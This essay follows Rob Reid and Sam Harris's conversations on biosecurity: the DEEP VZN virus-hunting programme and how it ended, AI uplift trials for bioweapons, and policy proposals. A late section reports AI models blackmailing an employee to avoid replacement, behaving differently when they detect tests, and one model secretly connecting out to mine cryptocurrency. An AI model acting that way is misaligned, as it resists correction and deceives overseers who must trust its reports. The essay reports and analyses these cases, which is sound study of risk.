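Harris liked the plan but asked who would enforce it, since a rogue state such as North Korea ignores international demands almost by definition. Reid replied that companies often prefer one set of rules to dozens, which makes a common standard for industry achievable. He mentioned the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer, but conceded that governments had no large projects of their own that depended on those gases, whereas they might well run secret biology programmes. He wanted something like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for states, but admitted that he had no "ready-made playbook" for getting it.

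Part of such a treaty already exists in the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1975. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous weapons programme after joining, so Reid's treaty would have to add verification. Reid objected to a ban on synthetic biology because people can practise biology almost invisibly, whereas nuclear work needs vast industrial plants. His treaty would face the same problem.

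Harris wanted the technology kept hard to acquire and found the thought of high-school students using it "fairly terrifying". Reid had been reading about students' projects, including a field kit for detecting poisonous mushrooms, and thought they were wonderful. He said that stopping the technology's spread would be tragic and impossible, so he preferred safeguards that block only particular dangerous uses. He also expected trained biologists to be society's best defenders, since nearly all of them oppose wiping out humanity.

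In practice the gap is narrower than this suggests, because Reid would deny pandemic-grade DNA to everyone, including virologists with the best motives. The remaining disagreement is about how selective safeguards can be. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, argued in Hear This Idea's *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research* that ordinary medical research, including work on gene therapy and vaccines, also produces methods that others could misuse. Safeguards aimed only at obviously dangerous projects would miss these methods.

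### DEEP VZN

The 2021 special led White House staff to invite Reid to brief senior biosecurity officials. Reid told Harris in 2026 that he learned of DEEP VZN through that visit. USAID launched this virus-discovery programme in October 2021 with $125 million for five years. Its researchers were to collect roughly 10,000 unknown viruses from wildlife in a dozen countries and test which ones could cause a pandemic. According to Reid and Esvelt, they would then publish the results and the genomes. An earlier USAID programme, PREDICT, had found about 1,200 viruses.

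USAID said the programme would help the world detect, prevent and respond to diseases that pass from animals to people. It would also have trained local staff to collect and analyse viruses safely, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*. Publishing genomes is normal scientific practice, and other researchers cannot check or use a finding without the data.

Esvelt estimated that about 30,000 people could build such a virus once they had its genome. In 2021 Reid had guessed that only hundreds could recreate smallpox. The two figures are compatible because smallpox is much harder to make, but neither is based on a count. In 2026 Harris remarked that trouble would follow even if only 1% of the 30,000 were unstable. That would be 300 people, but very few unstable people want to kill millions, so 300 is not an estimate of likely attackers.

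Esvelt gave a rough calculation on the podcast Hear This Idea. Suppose scientists identify one virus that could cause a pandemic, and knowing about it guarantees that it never spreads from animals to people. Nature probably contains hundreds of such viruses, so he put the chance that this one would have caused a pandemic within the century at about 1%. If publishing its genome creates a 1% risk *each year* that someone will release it, the expected number of deliberate pandemics over the century is about one. On those figures, publication would kill about a hundred times as many people as it saves.

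The annual 1% is a guess, but a far lower figure leads to the same conclusion for a single virus. At the lower of the two earlier rates of willing attackers, 30,000 able people would produce 0.15 attackers in a century, still 15 times the 0.01 natural pandemics prevented.

The calculation is less decisive for a large programme. Finding a hundred such viruses could, on Esvelt's generous assumption, prevent about one natural pandemic in the century. The number of willing attackers might hardly change, since most would need only one virus. At 0.15 attackers, the programme would save lives on balance if it prevented more than about 15% of those natural pandemics and if each attack did no more harm than one natural pandemic. Reid rejects the last condition, because an attacker could release several viruses at once in many airports.

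The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether identifying a virus helps to stop it, and on this point the critics had the better argument. Defenders of the programme expected a head start on vaccines. Esvelt answered that nobody can test whether a vaccine works against a virus that has never infected people. Reid overstated the problem when he said that researchers would not learn whether the vaccine was safe either, since early trials test safety without infecting anyone. But the head start would be short, because Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days and the long delays came afterwards. Public health workers can also watch for new infections where people and animals mix, and they do not need to rank viruses by danger first.

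Dennis Carroll, who had run PREDICT, offered a different defence. He accepted that someone could misuse a published genome but thought the risk already existed, according to a summary of *Recipes for Future Plagues*. The 1918 flu genome was already online. Esvelt and Reid disagreed strongly, and Reid stressed that the world would have no defences against the new viruses.

In the 2021 special, Reid wanted to "greatly expand our virus-hunting expertise" in places where diseases often jump from animals to people, and he spoke approvingly of a project that monitors viruses that have not yet made the jump. A year later, on the page for *Recipes for Future Plagues*, he called most of DEEP VZN's agenda "appallingly misguided" but said some of its plans could help. By 2026 he was calling all three steps really bad ideas, including the collecting. This at least partly reversed his earlier position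 on collecting, although his main example in 2021 was a Nigerian system that tests sick people rather than searching remote caves. His opposition to publication was consistent with his 2021 warning that a dangerous genome is a file anyone can copy.

### How the programme ended

Harris and Reid released the Esvelt interview on 28 February 2022 specifically to reach Samantha Power, the head of USAID. Russia had invaded Ukraine four days earlier, and her agency was busy there. Reid recalls hearing nothing for a couple of months. Then Daniel Schmachtenberger, who studies existential risk, took up the cause after a 12- or 13-hour brainstorm with Reid and several others. He brought in Helena, an organisation that assembles experts to work on global problems.

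Helena's staff learned that two Republican senators, Lindsey Graham and James Risch, had already written to USAID with concerns. A loose alliance then formed that included people from both parties, among them Chelsea Clinton, who has a master's degree in public health. Esvelt testified about the programme at a Senate hearing that summer. Reid says the pressure soon ensured that no work would go ahead, and that he was surprised when the programme formally ended a year later.

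Independent reporting supports much of this account but begins earlier. David Willman investigated the closure for *The BMJ*, and BMJ Group summarised his findings on 7 September 2023. In December 2021 two White House officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised Power to shut the programme down, and she promised a review. USAID told Senate aides in July 2023 that it was ending DEEP VZN, and confirmed this publicly in September, citing "the relative risks and impact of our programming". By then it had allocated about 10% of the money and had approved no fieldwork, as Fronteras Desk reported.

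Risch had more direct influence over the programme than any podcaster. In Vote Smart's *Risch on Termination of Virus Hunting Program*, he said he had put a hold on all its funding. *Biden administration quashes virus research after critics raise safety concerns* (Donovan Smith, 2023) also gives him a prominent part. BMJ Group's summary of Willman's findings credits officials and senators and does not mention the podcast. Reid says that he and Harris failed to persuade Power. The interview probably helped to widen the opposition, but Matheny and Gastfriend had advised Power at least eight weeks before its release.

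## Artificial intelligence in the conversation of March 2026

When Reid returned to Making Sense on 11 March 2026, he and Harris spent the first 22 minutes mostly on DEEP VZN. The free portion ends there, just as Reid turns to AI, and the rest is for subscribers only. Harris's published summary of the whole conversation lists AI's role in speeding up bioweapon development, open-science norms that could arm bad actors, biosurveillance, lone attackers and "chaos agents" as topics, but does not include the arguments. Reid's public case about AI is in his last remarks in the free portion and in an interview he gave six months later.

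Reid told Harris he doubted that even ten entities in the world in 2021 could have come up with a plan as dangerous as DEEP VZN, let alone carried it out. Neither Osama bin Laden nor a drug cartel could have done so. The plan needed a large budget, scientists, expensive laboratories and foreign partners. Yet one of those few entities did come up with it, and Reid was confident that the committee responsible included no mass murderers. He then described a near future in which "untold thousands of people" will be able to come up with ideas as bad or worse, and some of those people will mean harm.

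The programme shows how somebody can stop such mistakes by well-meaning people, though a single case cannot show how common they are. Senators and White House officials could press USAID in ways that nobody could press thousands of private researchers. However, AI can supply a dangerous idea much more easily than it can supply field teams in a dozen countries, which means that many more people will be able to think of such a programme than to run one. That is only partly reassuring, because an attacker would not need 10,000 viruses.

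### How AI could add to the number of able people

Kevin Esvelt had estimated that 30,000 people could build a virus from a published genome. When Reid repeated the figure in March, one of the two men, apparently Harris, pointed out that it was "pre-AI". Those people had learned to do this through years of training. Cheaper laboratory tools make them faster but do less for someone who doesn't know which tool to use or why an experiment failed. An AI system can answer that person's questions at any hour, as an experienced colleague would. The number of capable people could therefore grow faster than it would with such tools alone. If the share of them willing to attack stays the same, the expected number of attackers grows in proportion.

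AI might also shorten the time between wanting to attack and being able to. Most suicidal crises would end before a person could finish a degree in virology, but if AI cut the training from years to months, more people would still want to attack when they finished. This could matter more than the total number of people able to attack, since someone who learns in order to attack has already decided to do it.

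Harbinger (2026) summarises Reid's current view in the notes to their interview, *Pandemic Prevention in an Age of Printable Pathogens*, which say that the scariest scenario is the passage of time rather than a Soviet-style weapons complex. This is nearly the same as Reid's 2021 argument about exponential technology. The opening line of the notes adds AI, describing "amateur mad scientists" who use it to engineer pandemics, though that wording is the show's.

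In 2021 Reid also told Harris that computing offered no precedent for handling synthetic biology, because computing had posed no innate existential risk for its first 50 years. Society could let programmers experiment, then deal with any damage afterwards. If AI can help someone make a pathogen, that approach no longer suits all of computing either.

### What the uplift trials found

Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much an AI system adds to what a person could do with other tools. On written work, the uplift is large. In a trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, small groups had up to two days to write a weapons-related plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the company's Claude Opus 4 model scored 63%. In February 2026, researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio reported that, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, novices with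 language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted.

A laboratory trial gave a different result. Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of basic laboratory tasks with or without AI. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of the group that had only the internet. This supports Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that tacit knowledge spreads slowly.

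The trial is weaker support than it looks, though, because so few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

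Complete beginners may be the wrong people to test. A trained biologist from a neighbouring field already has the practical skills and mainly lacks specialised knowledge, which is what AI supplies best. In January 2026 Wiblin interviewed Richard Moulange, an AI and biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The interview's introduction describes Anthropic research in which biologists with doctorates did meaningfully better at weapons-relevant tasks with AI, and the effect grew with each generation of models.

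John Sotos had counted about 180,000 people who published repeatedly on genetic techniques. If AI made all of them able to attack, and one person in 20 million became willing each year, the chance of an attacker would reach 50% in about 77 years. At Sotos's own rate of one in a million, it would take less than four years. The uplift trials can improve the estimate of how many people are able, but they don't measure how many are willing, which affects the result just as much.

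AI companies have added safeguards before being certain that their models are dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help to people with a basic scientific education. In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. These decisions show that the companies took the risk seriously, but do not prove that anyone can now build a weapon with a chatbot.

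### The alarmed and the less alarmed

Bill Gates told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein in September that AI had "crossed the bio threshold early this year", according to *The most dangerous thing* (Constantin, 2026). Gates said that only nation states used to be able to design a new pathogen, but small groups with the latest tools can now do it. He made the same claim about cyberattacks, citing models that find bugs in code that people had checked for more than 20 years. The article gives no comparable evidence for biology.

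The economics writer Noah Smith goes further and calls AI biosecurity the most pressing issue facing the species. In *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), he compares the human body to computer code with exploitable vulnerabilities. Natural viruses kill people by accident while they reproduce, so a virus designed to kill could be much deadlier. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Moulange similarly noted that engineers already make materials much stronger than anything in nature. He worried that AI could help even a state as capable as Russia build something worse than any natural disease.

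Smith's weakest argument is that the current wave of cyberattacks shows plenty of people are willing to ask AI for deadly pathogens. Most people who break into computers want money or secrets, which they couldn't enjoy in a pandemic that might kill them too. Mass shootings, which Reid cites, are better evidence that some people want to kill, but they are far from showing that anyone wants to kill millions.

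There is some direct evidence that people ask AI for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) begins with five cases, which Anthropic had made public, of people who sought this help from Claude while hiding which country they were in. That is worrying, but the concealment alone doesn't show what they intended, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia, and a scientist there would have to hide the country to use it for anything.

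Jason Kaelber is a structural virologist at Rutgers University whose laboratory works on detecting and designing viruses. According to the notes to a later interview, *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026), he thinks the danger is real but does not threaten civilisation, and that much of the safety debate focuses on the wrong targets. He wants a practical course between alarmism and dismissiveness.

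Reid disagrees about the worst case. He asked Harris to imagine seven pathogens emerging at once from 20 airports, and said he didn't know how people would survive it. In his scenario, society fails even if the viruses don't infect everyone, because delivery drivers, police officers and power workers decide that their wages aren't worth the risk to their families, and food and electricity run out. This claim is as much about how workers behave as about virology, and neither virologists nor Reid has special authority on it. Covid-19 offers little guidance because, as both men said in March, it was far less lethal than the viruses they fear.

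The disagreement matters less for most policy than it seems. An attack that killed one person in a thousand would not end civilisation, but the risk of one would still justify heavy spending on prevention. The worst case matters more for drastic measures, such as withholding a useful AI model from the public altogether.

### The AI that nobody controls

Harris has devoted several other episodes to AI, most of them about a danger that requires no attacker. In June 2025 he interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and main author of the scenario "AI 2027". According to the page for Making Sense's *Countdown to Superintelligence* (2025), they discussed alignment, deliberate deception by language models and what an intelligence explosion might look like. That September he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.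 In Making Sense's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), they argued that developers "grow" modern AI systems through training instead of programming them line by line, and so cannot be sure what goals result. They also argued that a system with almost any goal will try to survive and acquire resources, because both help it achieve that goal.

In 2016, Harris refused to put a date on superintelligence, but he has since become more specific. When *Making Sense* previewed the podcast series *The Last Invention*, he described "a tightrope walk to perform successfully now, like in this generation".

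Sam Harris gave his fullest recent statement on AI a month after the conversation with Reid, in the Making Sense episode *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026). His guest was Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, who is not related to him. Sam Harris argued that superintelligence could take many more unaligned forms than aligned ones, so nobody should expect to build an aligned one by chance. This is true, but developers don't pick a system at random. Like the argument in his TED talk, this one is strong only if training and testing fail on systems cleverer than the testers.

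Tristan Harris offered evidence that these methods are already failing. In an Anthropic experiment, models learned from a fictional company's emails that they were about to be replaced, and they tried to blackmail an employee. He said that all the leading models did this between 79% and 96% of the time. That range is correct for the five best-known results, but some of the 16 models Anthropic tested did so much less often. He added that Anthropic had since reduced the behaviour considerably through training, but that models now often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Sam Harris called this "genuinely sinister". It is the most relevant finding for his argument, because a developer who relies on testing needs the model to behave the same way afterwards.

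His guest's other example was a model at the Chinese company Alibaba. During training, and without being asked, it set up a hidden connection to the outside world and began mining cryptocurrency. Both cases make the fear of uncontrolled AI less hypothetical than it was in 2016, although neither system came close to permanently escaping human control.

### Why one defence does not cover both dangers

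Sam Harris distinguishes the danger of misaligned AI from the danger of people misusing AI. He told his guest on Making Sense that alignment is "arguably the scariest problem" but "fully divorceable" from the others. Even if God handed humanity a perfectly aligned superintelligence, he said, someone who could use it to cure cancer could also use it to synthesise and spread a terrible virus. His examples have moved closer to Reid's concerns since he drew a similar distinction on The Diary Of A CEO three years earlier, when the near-term misuse he feared was mostly a flood of fake articles and documentaries.

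He did not say what the division means for policy, but it implies that each danger needs its own defences. However much a human attacker learns from AI, they must still obtain biological material, and the disease must spread from person to person. Suppliers can refuse the order, laboratories can detect the outbreak, and masks and clean air can slow it. These defences work whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or a person, and detection, masks and clean air also work against natural diseases.

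A misaligned superintelligence would not need to go through any of those steps. Screening would be an obstacle if it used a pathogen, but it could also break into computer systems, move money or persuade people to act for it, so closing one route would not contain it. The remedies have to apply to the system itself, during training and before anyone gives it access to the outside world. However, a system that does what its user wants does not protect people from a user who wants to kill them.

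The dangers also differ in how much failure people can tolerate. In Harbinger's notes, Reid returns to his comparison with airport screening and explains that he wants to make attacks so difficult that only a large conspiracy could succeed, because police and intelligence agencies are good at catching those. Screening helped reduce hijackings, as did a 1973 agreement between the United States and Cuba to punish or return hijackers. A barrier that stops most attackers is well worth having, but a safeguard that works most of the time is not good enough for superintelligence if Harris is right that humanity gets only one chance with it.

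AI also weakens Reid's reasoning about conspiracies. An attacker might need accomplices partly because no single person knows enough, and AI can supply the missing knowledge without the risk that an accomplice will reveal the plot. The barrier would then be the things AI cannot supply, such as materials and practical skill. That makes DNA screening more important than it was in 2021.

Some precautions would help against both dangers. A company that tests a model thoroughly before release may discover that it gives dangerous advice or deceives its testers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it can't recall the copies or stop anyone from removing the safeguards.

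### What they ask of companies and governments

Reid's requests are mostly for governments. According to Harbinger's notes, he wants DNA screening to be free as well as mandatory, which would remove the savings that tempted some suppliers to skip it. He also wants laboratories to sequence wastewater from international airports, and he wants stockpiles of protective gear for frontline workers and germicidal ultraviolet light in schools and hospitals. The gear is meant to address his fear that those workers will stay at home. He puts the cost at a small fraction of the defence budget. Helena's *Rob Reid* lists pandemic resilience and energy-efficient AI chips among his venture fund's areas of investment, so the fund has a financial stake in the subject.

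None of those measures is a duty for AI companies, and Reid asked nothing of these companies in the free part of the March conversation. His 2021 principle was that the people closest to a fast-moving technology must imagine its worst uses and prevent them. That seems to cover AI companies, but it doesn't settle whether they should withhold a model, keep its weights secret or report suspicious users.

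Gates is more definite, telling Klein that relying on the industry to regulate itself is "insane" and that he wants safeguards and monitoring in every model. Constantin reports that open-source models could stay free but would have to run on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still in place. That would be hard to enforce on people who run a model on their own machines. Gates also complained that Anthropic had made its filters too strict, so that people who ask about cancer get a smaller model. Stricter safeguards will catch more legitimate researchers, because much of the biology used in medicine can also be used for weapons.

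*Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for several layers of defence now that scientists have used AI to produce novel viruses. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), is similarly broad, with chapters ranging from AI models and DNA screening to detection and emergency response. It also treats attribution, the ability to trace an attack to its source, as a form of deterrence. Attribution may restrain states, but it will do little to deter the lone attacker Reid fears, who expects to die anyway.

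Sam Harris's requests mostly concerned the race between companies and countries. He wanted the United States and China to make "a carve out for the end of the world", an agreement to cooperate on this danger even if they distrust each other on everything else. He said that at most ten or so people in America would have to change their minds, and suspected that it might take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to change them. He credited Anthropic with a somewhat better ethic than its rivals, partly because it had just withheld a model from the public over cybersecurity fears. Tristan Harris proposed specific laws, including prison for anyone who lets an AI improve itself without human involvement, and product liability for AI companies. Sam Harris neither adopted nor rejected these proposals.

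He complained that no American regulation "is going to force anyone to do anything". That was a slight exaggeration, since a California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It covers expert-level help with biological weapons and models that evade their developers' control. But it mainly requires disclosure and sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that AI biosecurity needs more than voluntary safeguards, and he wants clear triggers for action before a crisis.
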